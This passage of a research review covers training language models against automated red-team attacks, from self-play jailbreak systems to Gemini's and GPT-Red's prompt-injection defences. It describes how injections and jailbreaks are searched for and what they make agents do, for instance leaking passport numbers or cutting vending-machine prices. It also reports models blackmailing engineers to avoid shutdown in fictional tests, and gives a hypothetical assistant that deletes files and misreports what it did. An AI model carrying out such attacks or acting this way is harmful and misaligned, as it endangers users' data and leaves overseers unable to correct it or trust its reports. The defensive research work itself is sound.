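where $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy, $\pi_D$ the target's, $y_A$ the prompt and $y_D$ the reply. The score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. This resembles the formula of Mądry and colleagues, but the attacker can use any prompt it is able to write, with no set $S$ of small changes. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. The theorem states that the target then replies safely to every prompt.

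To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some prompt still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium score could not be higher than −1. But the target could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game was not at equilibrium. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. "Safe" here also means only that the judge rated the reply safe.

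For comparison, the team trained the model only as the target, on a fixed set of requests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. "Ordinary data" means they also fine-tuned the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | HarmBench ASR (jailbreaks) | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
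| Target only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| Target only, with ordinary data | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, with ordinary data | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Self-play reduced most of the attack success rates further, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of an attacker that adapts. Liu and colleagues describe target-only training as training against a static attacker, but their appendix indicates that the target-only model trained on plain requests, while the attacker disguised half of the self-play model's requests. Self-play also produced about 50% more training samples. In the earlier WildJailbreak experiment, training on plain requests alone left the model vulnerable to most disguised ones, so a static attacker that disguised the same requests might have produced much of self-play's gain.

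When training included ordinary data, self-play's advantage over target-only training also depended on the test. The comparison covered four models that already had standard safety training, three from the Qwen family and one Llama model. On WildJailbreak's attacks, self-play gave all four a lower attack success rate than target-only training did. On the outside DAN jailbreaks, it did worse on all four, but by at most 0.9 points. The plain requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, but the disguised requests used in the test were not part of training.

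Liu and colleagues also attacked the three Qwen models with programs that adapt to the target. One of these, X-Teaming, uses language models to plan a conversation that approaches a harmful goal through innocent-looking questions. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the smallest model, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. The test had 50 goals, so the drop from 88% to 80% is a difference of four. These tests compare the self-play models only with the originals, so they don't show whether target-only training would have done as well.

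The evidence that updating the target improves the attacker is stronger. An attacker trained against a fixed target used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. GPT-4o classified the attacks using the 35 techniques from WildTeaming. Yun and colleagues also found that periodically retraining the target makes a generator's prompts more varied.

Self-play alone lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 36.9 to 21.0. Adding ordinary data raised the score to 38.1 but made the model somewhat less resistant to attacks, as the table shows. The reasoning step mattered more on Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 2.4% of the time, but the model answered 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 85.2% when it reasoned first.

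### Training the judge as well

In both systems the judge stays fixed, so the target has many chances to learn the judge's blind spots. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed judge can't stay reliable over a long run, and they train the judge along with the attacker and the target. They use three separate copies of a Qwen3 model and update them in turn, in the order attacker, target, judge.

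The attacker disguises harmful requests with nine techniques. It gains reward when an attack succeeds against several models and loses reward when an attack resembles its earlier successes. The judge sorts the target's replies into three classes. The target scores −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. A safe partial answer can therefore score higher than a refusal, unlike in Liu and colleagues' scheme.

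All three models can drift together. Suppose the judge starts to accept harmful instructions that open with a warning. The target gets a reward of 1 for such replies and writes more of them. The attacker gets no reward for the prompts that draw them, so it moves on to others. The attack success rate measured inside the loop falls while the target becomes less safe. To prevent this, TriPlay-RL takes the judge's training labels from a vote among separate expert models, which can correct the judge unless they make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues still warn that repeated training could amplify the judge's errors.

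Results on public tests suggest that there was no severe drift. After ten iterations, the ASR of the 14-billion-parameter target fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. The target kept its scores on mathematics, science and programming, but the team did not measure over-refusal. The eight-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on an internal three-way test rose from 54.9% to 64.3%, so it still got more than a third of cases wrong. The largest judge had little room to improve and went from 97.0% to 98.2%. The study did not include a run with a frozen judge, so we don't know whether training the judge made the target any safer.

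Tan and colleagues tested what the loop contributes to the attacker by training attackers with and without updates to the other two roles, and with and without the penalty for repetition. The diversity score runs from 0 to 1.

| Other roles updated | Repetition penalty | Diversity | ASR on Nemotron Nano 8B | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
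| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker trained with neither the penalty nor updates to the other roles nearly always beat the weaker model but almost never beat the stronger one. Updating the other roles increased diversity much more than the penalty did. A developer who measured only success against Nemotron would have ranked the four attackers in the wrong order for building a varied training set.

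### A new training recipe for each round

MART and the two self-play systems each repeat one training procedure. Zheng and colleagues' ReSI system instead searches for a new combination of attacks, training method and settings in each round, and keeps the result only if it passes a set of checks.

Each round starts with three programs attacking the current model, using requests from WildJailbreak's training data. DARWIN finds, alters and combines attack strategies, JailbreakSkill refines reusable techniques by analysing its failures, and MAGIC uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a target that is also being trained. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5, and only attacks whose replies score 5, meaning full compliance, enter the training pool.

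The system then runs small trials that pair each source of attacks with each of three training methods. The first is supervised training on A3-style pairs of harmful and benign requests, the second is RL with a reward based on AlphaAlign's, and the third is critic training, which teaches the target model to judge its own replies. In critic training, a stronger model critiques each reply and labels it safe or unsafe, and the target learns to reproduce the critique and the label. By default, each trial uses 512 successful attacks and stops after 128 supervised updates or eight RL iterations. The system ranks the trials by how much they lower the ASR on 128 held-out requests. It can also repeat one trial with up to 2,048 attacks if the gain was small but many more attacks are available.

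The best two combinations go on to full training with all the successful attacks from their source. GPT-4o then chooses up to three permitted revisions for each phase of training.

| Result of full training | Revision |
|---|---|
| Small safety gain | Add attacks from another source |
| More refusals of harmless requests | Add benign counterparts or sample them more often |
| Worse instruction following | Make 15% or 20% of the data general tasks, or halve the learning rate or the number of updates |
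| Supervised model passes the checks | Continue with RL from that model |

The checks form a gate. For a candidate $M'$ trained from the current model $M_t$, the gate requires

$$\text{ASR}(M') < \text{ASR}(M_t), \qquad B(M') \ge B(M_0) - 3, \qquad I(M') \ge I(M_0) - 3$$

where $B$ is the percentage of harmless requests that the model fully answers, $I$ is its percentage score for following instructions, and $M_0$ is the model before the first round. Comparing $B$ and $I$ with $M_0$ matters. If each round could lose three points relative to the previous one, three rounds could lose nine. The gate is a coarse one, though, because the standard setting uses only 50 harmless requests. One extra refusal costs two points and passes, while two extra refusals fail.

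If several candidates pass, the one with the largest safety gain becomes the target for the next round. If none passes, the search ends and the current model stays.

By the second round for Qwen3.6-27B, few plain WildJailbreak requests succeeded, so the team also measured safety with H-CoT, an attack that interferes with a model's reasoning about safety. After a small trial of critic training on JailbreakSkill's attacks, H-CoT's success rate was 16%. The full run used four times as many examples, but H-CoT's success rate was higher, at 26%, and instruction following fell to 92% from the original model's 98%. The larger run also changed the data mix and the number of updates, so the extra examples may not have caused the worse results. This version failed the gate. After 20 steps of RL on it, H-CoT's success rate was 4% and instruction following was 96%, and the new version passed.

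The system accepted two rounds of updates each for Qwen and Ministral-3-14B, three for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one for Safin-1. Each search stopped because no candidate in the next round passed the gate.

None of the training attacks came from X-Teaming. Zheng and colleagues tested this attack method on 159 harmful goals, with up to ten plans of seven turns each, and counted a goal as reached if any reply scored 5. Liu and colleagues used different settings, so their results aren't comparable with these. The table compares ReSI with A3 and with MAGIC used as a full training method. Safin has no MAGIC result because its training software doesn't support RL.

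| Model | Original | A3 | MAGIC | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.50% | 64.15% | 16.98% | 16.98% |
| Ministral | 100.00% | 95.60% | 78.62% | 27.67% |
| DeepSeek | 98.74% | 57.23% | 97.48% | 37.74% |
| Safin | 64.78% | 58.49% | – | 43.40% |

Retraining cut X-Teaming's mean attack success rate (ASR) from 86.01% to 31.45%, a large improvement against an adaptive attack that was absent from training. Among four leading models tested without retraining, the most resistant was GPT-5.6-Luna, with an ASR of 56.69%. All four retrained models improved, but X-Teaming still reached more than a quarter of its goals on every one except Qwen.

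MAGIC matched ReSI on Qwen and did slightly better on WildJailbreak's test attacks, with an ASR of 0.40% compared with 0.45%. But MAGIC lowered the share of harmless XSTest questions that Qwen answered from 96.0% to 92.0%, while ReSI raised it to 98.8%. MAGIC barely improved DeepSeek, so ReSI's clearest advantage over MAGIC is consistency across models. ReSI could also draw on both competing methods, and took some of its attacks from MAGIC and one of its training methods from A3.

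The side effects also varied. Ministral's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. The gate did not check for this kind of loss. Ministral and Safin each answered seven fewer of the 250 harmless XSTest questions than before, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, while DeepSeek answered more.

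All the comparisons are single runs, so nobody knows how much the results would change if the team repeated the whole search. The same judging procedure selected the training attacks and scored the safety tests. It counts an attack as successful only if the reply scores 5, although a reply that scores 4 already contains explicitly prohibited material. The H-CoT results are weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks than the X-Teaming results, because the team used H-CoT results to choose between versions of the model. In Qwen's second round, for example, they chose the version from step 20 over the one from step 50, which had an H-CoT ASR of 8%. Some of the XSTest questions and instruction-following prompts appeared in both the gate and the final tests.

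### Separating repetition from search and extra training

ReSI's results show that the complete system works, but not that repeating the cycle caused the improvement. Each new round also gives the model more training, and the system chooses the best of many trial runs. The study doesn't report test results after each round or include a comparison model trained once with the same total amount of training and search. Safin's result on X-Teaming fell from 64.78% to 43.40% (lower is better) after only one accepted round, so a large gain is possible without repetition.

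DeepSeek's training records come closest to a clean comparison. Its first two rounds used the same method, number of examples and settings. Only the source of the attacks changed, from WildJailbreak's prompts to new ones that JailbreakSkill wrote against the updated model. Even X-Teaming results from after each round would not show whether attacking the updated model made a difference, because a second round of training on more attacks against the original model might have helped just as much.

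A developer could test whether attacking the updated model helps by running the cycle twice, with the same number of rounds, training and search effort. In one run, the attackers would always face the latest model. In the other, they would keep attacking the original model while the developer trained a separate copy on the results. If both final models were equally resistant to held-out attacks, the benefit would have come from more data and training, and the developer could collect all the attacks at the start. MART lacks this comparison too. It varied how the attacker worked, but every version updated the target model after each round.

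The 20-round experiment from 2021 did include such a control, and attacking the updated model gave an advantage only on the paragraphs used in training. But people wrote those attacks, and an automated attacker depends more on a changing target because it tends to settle on one technique, as both self-play studies found. For automated attacks, the best-supported reason to keep updating the target is therefore to keep the attacks varied. It is still unknown whether the retrained model then resists unfamiliar attacks better than it would after equally long training on varied attacks against the original model.

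## Attack-driven training in production models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, which researchers can retrain many times under controlled conditions. Google and OpenAI have published accounts of training commercial models on automated attacks. The companies use more realistic tasks and far more computation, but they mostly compare successive products, which differ in much more than their safety training.

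### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect injections. In the tests, a conversation contains a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry that contains an injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the private detail to the attacker, and a program can check whether it did. The attacker doesn't know the detail in advance, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

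Google used three programs to search for such injections. TAP explores a tree of rewrites and keeps those that bring Gemini's output closest to the function call the attacker wants. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's probability of complying. Beam Search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps the ones that increase this probability. Finding a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

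Each search produced only a few successful injections. To build a training set, the team gave these to a language model as examples and had it adapt them to other scenarios and writing styles. This produced thousands of successful attacks.

To get correct responses, the team ran the attacked conversations again with a warning at the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. They kept the responses in which the attack failed, and a classifier removed any that tried to follow the injection. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses and trained it with RL. Because the model had read the injection before responding, its responses could mention the attack to the user, unlike responses saved from a run without the injection. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 warns the user.

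The team included the email tool in training but kept the calendar tool out. They first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections written against Gemini 2.0. These tests used five tools absent from training. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team then ran the search programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each program's best injection obtained a passport number.

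| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the mean of the six differences in percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best program, and TAP still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. The training hadn't covered the calendar tool and gave almost no protection against TAP there. The team acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only fixed attacks.

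Gemini 2.5 also follows instructions better than Gemini 2.0, which can make a model easier to attack. Without the attack data, Gemini 2.5 might have been more vulnerable than Gemini 2.0, in which case the table understates the benefit of training. To find out, Google would have had to test a copy of Gemini 2.5 trained without that data.

In one test, a single warning in the prompt did more to prevent leaks than the training did. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 revealed the passport number in 10.8% of calendar conversations attacked by TAP, and Gemini 2.5 did so in 6.2%. The warning suits this test because it forbids exactly what the attacker wants, but it would get in the way of a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent.

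### Training on conflicts between instructions

In *IH-Challenge*, a smaller OpenAI project, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks messages by their source. System messages from the model's provider rank highest, followed by messages from the product's developer, messages from the user, and text returned by tools.

Let $C_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source $i$, and $B_{i-1}$ the set that the higher-ranked sources allow. The allowed set then becomes

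$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if at least one response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN, a user can get an answer in French but can't get the PIN.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't prevent the invoice attack, because the assistant can both write the summary the user requested and forward the invoice as the attacker instructed. The model also needs a rule that instructions in an email carry no authority.

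Each training task has a high-ranked instruction, a slot for a lower-ranked message and a short program that checks the response. The instructions are deliberately easy to follow, such as including a particular word or writing valid JSON, so a failure usually means the model handled the conflict badly. Some tasks only look like conflicts. For example, the developer might give the model a password and state that it isn't confidential, in which case the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

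During RL, an attacker model writes a message to fill the slot, checks whether the current target fails, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. The attacker's weights don't change, but its attacks become harder as training continues because it searches for weaknesses in an improving target.

The team then hired 127 remote workers to attack the original and retrained models, with a bounty for success. The workers revised their attacks and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. They made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 compared with 33). This is good evidence of resistance to adaptive human attackers, and unlike the Gemini results, it compares a model with a retrained copy of itself. But the workers attacked the same 19 types of task used in training.

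The model's measured improvement in resisting prompt injection depended heavily on the benchmark. Its resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed attacks and from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

Training without the tasks that only looked like conflicts slightly raised the model's average score for resisting attacks, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But it lowered the model's score on over-refusal tests, where higher is better, from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these tasks, training made the model somewhat worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

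Finally, the team used RL to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, so the target had learnt to resist the frozen attacker much better than it resisted one that could learn. A second model that checked the target's responses slowed this rise but didn't stop it. Guo and colleagues end by asking what would happen if the attacker and the target trained together, which is how OpenAI trained GPT-Red.

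### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

OpenAI already had many tasks for teaching its models to browse the web, write code and use services such as email. Wallace and colleagues convert these into attack environments by interrupting a task when the target model reads outside material. GPT-Red can then edit one designated part of that material, such as the body of an email, a region of a web page or a local file. It can't change privileged files, such as the file where users store standing instructions for a coding agent. OpenAI can also convert new kinds of task as it adds them to its training.

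Some environments require GPT-Red to put its attack in an image, such as a scanned receipt or an advertisement on a web page. If the image replaces one the target needs, the new image must keep the facts required for the user's task.

GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original material. It can test draft attacks on the target, and sometimes receives everything the target did in response and the probability of each token. It then submits one final attack, and training discards the test runs. In an experiment with a frozen attacker, revising one attack after each test worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with more attempts.

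For prompt injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the attacker's goal. The target model earns a reward if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score, and the target is trained to lower it.

Programs and language models check each attack, and an invalid attack gets no reward. For example, an injection may have to match the format of a tool's normal output or stay under a length limit. The checks also reject a jailbreak that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the reply.

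These rules don't prevent every false success. In one of the paper's examples, a developer forbids symbols and pictograms, the user asks for an answer in Chinese, and the checking program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. Checking responses with code removes one source of judge error, but the code can still misapply the developer's rule.

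### Training against varied targets

In early experiments with a single target, attackers often ended up using only a narrow set of techniques. The team therefore trained them against many targets with different strengths. In one run with nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one target often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learnt to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well mainly against that target and were more likely to repeat themselves.

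The final version of GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models, including GPT-5.5. This training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that attackers can't use it.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition, which involved Gray Swan, several AI developers and government institutes. Wallace and colleagues report that, against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers in 13%. Part of this difference comes from being able to test drafts on the target. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit one attack untested, and considerably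 better when it could test. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

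### How the attacks entered GPT-5.6's training

GPT-Red trained through self-play with targets other than GPT-5.6. After that training ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6 and included them in that model's RL training, alongside its ordinary capability and safety tasks.

Earlier production models were also trained on attacks from less capable versions of GPT-Red. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. By either account, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both had such training, so comparing them does not show how a model with it differs from one without it.

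The team tried each indirect injection repeatedly against a target and measured how often it succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain (such as web search) and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools.

### Results by level of test

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
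|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | The attacks, and in some sets the tasks or the whole domain | Resisted over 50% of attacks on each set, and up to 89% |
| User messages that imitate the model's own reasoning | Probably only the wording | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| New searches by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | The scenarios and the attacks | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
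| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | The attackers and the scenarios | None succeeded |

Testing on the stronger half of the attacks is harder than testing on a random sample, but it does not show that the model resists new techniques, because both halves came from the same generator and probably share many techniques. The held-out datasets and the coding tasks are better evidence that the gain extends to other settings, although GPT-Red wrote those attacks too. On the hardest set, nearly half of the attacks may still succeed. Some of the remaining failures come from ambiguous tasks or scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from reaching 100%.

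The 95.9% result shows that OpenAI largely fixed a known weakness. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered the technique, so GPT-5.6's training data probably included examples of it. The rise from 5.2% is measured against GPT-5.1, which is several models older.

Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded in the new searches, which is a stronger result than the same rate on old attacks because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6. But this rate is an average over attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 46%. Products also add safeguards that the test left out.

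People wrote the competition attacks independently of GPT-Red, but they did so before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not revise attacks that failed against it. Gemini 2.5 also did well on old attacks, but it failed in 94.6% of calendar conversations when TAP could adapt to it. In an earlier test, workers attacked the retrained GPT-5-Mini directly, but the GPT-Red paper reports no such test of GPT-5.6.

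The failure rate was even lower for direct injections than for indirect ones. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. They also say that the training did not affect general capabilities or cause over-refusal, but give no figures for either claim.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red

OpenAI changes many parts of its training between models, so improvements across GPT versions don't show how much GPT-Red contributed. An experiment with a smaller GPT-5-series model provides a better comparison. OpenAI trained the model on instruction-hierarchy tasks against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its attacks on the target, and one that learnt alongside the target. Training against the third attacker improved resistance fastest and gave the best final result.

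This comparison supports training the attacker as well as the target, but it covers only direct injections. The tests may also favour self-play, because five of the paper's six main direct-injection benchmarks come from OpenAI's own attackers, mostly trained ones, and a target that trained against a similar attacker would have an advantage on them. The sixth is a public collection, TensorTrust. The experiment also doesn't compare self-play with the same amount of training on varied attacks collected in advance.

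Jailbreak results offer a rough check on whether targeted training caused GPT-5.6's gains against prompt injections. If general improvements had made the model more resistant to every kind of attack, it should also have become harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 in conversations where the attacker could adapt. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages, and OpenAI describes training GPT-5.6 on its prompt injections but not on its jailbreaks. The results therefore fit the idea that targeted training caused the gains, but they are weak evidence because many of the injection results compare GPT-5.6 with models older than GPT-5.5.

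The system card also includes two sets of known prompt injections. The easier set targets connected services such as email. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of these attacks, so later models had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.3 Instant, another earlier model, had the same score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to the models. The harder set targets search and calls to other software. Resistance to these attacks rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card has no score for GPT-5.5, so we can't tell how much of the last increase came with GPT-5.6.

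### Tests from outside OpenAI

The main outside comparison comes from a benchmark that Anthropic, a competitor, developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks, according to the technology news site TechFeed. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, based on figures reproduced by Schneier on Security.

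| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored barely higher than GPT-5.5. Anthropic helped design the test, which is a reason for caution about its own model's lead. But Anthropic's involvement doesn't readily explain why the two OpenAI models scored almost the same.

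The low rates in OpenAI's own tests are consistent with the 20.0%. Single attempts on Anthropic's benchmark succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, close to the result of GPT-Red's new searches. The attacks and scenarios differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The lack of progress since GPT-5.5 is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results. Wallace and colleagues found that resistance to GPT-Red improved with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-5.6 may have learnt to resist GPT-Red's attacks without becoming much more resistant to others. Several models in earlier experiments showed this pattern when they faced attacks from a different generator. Or the improvement may apply to kinds of injection that are rare in Anthropic's benchmark. One outside test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is better evidence than OpenAI's tests of how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks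 that GPT-Red did not write.

The two companies' tests also rank the smaller GPT-5.6 models differently. Terra was more resistant than Sol on OpenAI's harder set of known injections (94.6% compared with 91.0%), but on Anthropic's benchmark, attackers succeeded 1.5 times as often against Terra as against Sol. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could choose the wrong model.

Another public benchmark, LivePI, includes GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had probably trained on attacks from an early version of GPT-Red. A leaderboard copied on Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists its attack success rate as 27.2% in May 2026, compared with 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for the open model Kimi K2.5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leaderboard is second-hand and has few details of the test, but there is no sign in it that OpenAI's early training had put the model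 ahead of its competitors.

In Anthropic's own test, its browser agent with Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's best results also come from its own tests. Anthropic trains on attacks too. Wallace and colleagues cite its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of RL against malicious inputs. But the published scores are for finished models or products, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from that training.

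Google's later disclosures are less detailed. VentureBeat reports that the Gemini 3 model card describes improvements over earlier models but gives no absolute attack success rates for different settings and no results for repeated attempts. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test of the previous generation of models, attack success rates against rivals of Claude Opus 4.5, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%. That test used different attacks from the Gemini 2.5 study, so it doesn't show whether Google's training improved.

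## Retraining against misbehaviour found in audits

In most of the earlier examples, somebody attacked the model. An *audit* also looks for misbehaviour that occurs without an attacker, such as lying about its work or exceeding its instructions. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to archive old newsletters. Although no message contains an instruction to do so, the assistant deletes a folder of contracts to free up space and then reports that it only archived newsletters.

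The developer can't repair this the way it would the invoice attack, because there is no hostile line to remove and so no clean run that would supply the correct actions. The underlying fault is also unclear. The assistant may be confused about folders, or it may be generally willing to exceed its permissions and hide that it did so, perhaps only when storage is short and nobody seems to be watching. Training it never to delete folders would fix neither fault. *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a 2026 paper on contextual safety training, makes the general point that nobody can list every real requirement, so a model has to apply context beyond the particular rules it saw in training.

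### Training on scenarios that resemble the audit

In fictional tests of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, whereas the tests gave the model tools and a goal to pursue.

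The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the tests. Claude wrote situations in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and in the training transcripts the assistant declined to do so. The team also tried training on data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

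| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons in the responses | about 3% |
| A set almost three times as large, with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the developer loses a way of detecting misbehaviour while most of the misbehaviour remains. Training on the advice data gave the best results on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, although it used only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the large scenario set.

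The last row of the table suggests that training data doesn't work better just because it is unlike the test. In the final step of building the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the advice data was less effective than the plain scenarios. The two kinds of data therefore differ in how Claude wrote the responses as well as in their subject, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

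Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, was trained on artificial scenarios of this kind. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only supporting evidence. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one jailbreak. They object when the audit finding is a symptom of a wider problem.

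### Automated researchers and ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods for faults of this kind. They first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the revision, they chose a more modest title and softened their claim that the chosen methods preserved general capability to "largely preserves".

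The study covers ten failures. Two of them, jailbreaks and prompt injection, involve an attacker. For each failure, the agents had access to scores on three to five benchmarks but no information about one held-out test.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | New questions, with pushback over several turns |
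| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Agents that use tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
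| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | A different privacy regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices in text adventure games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

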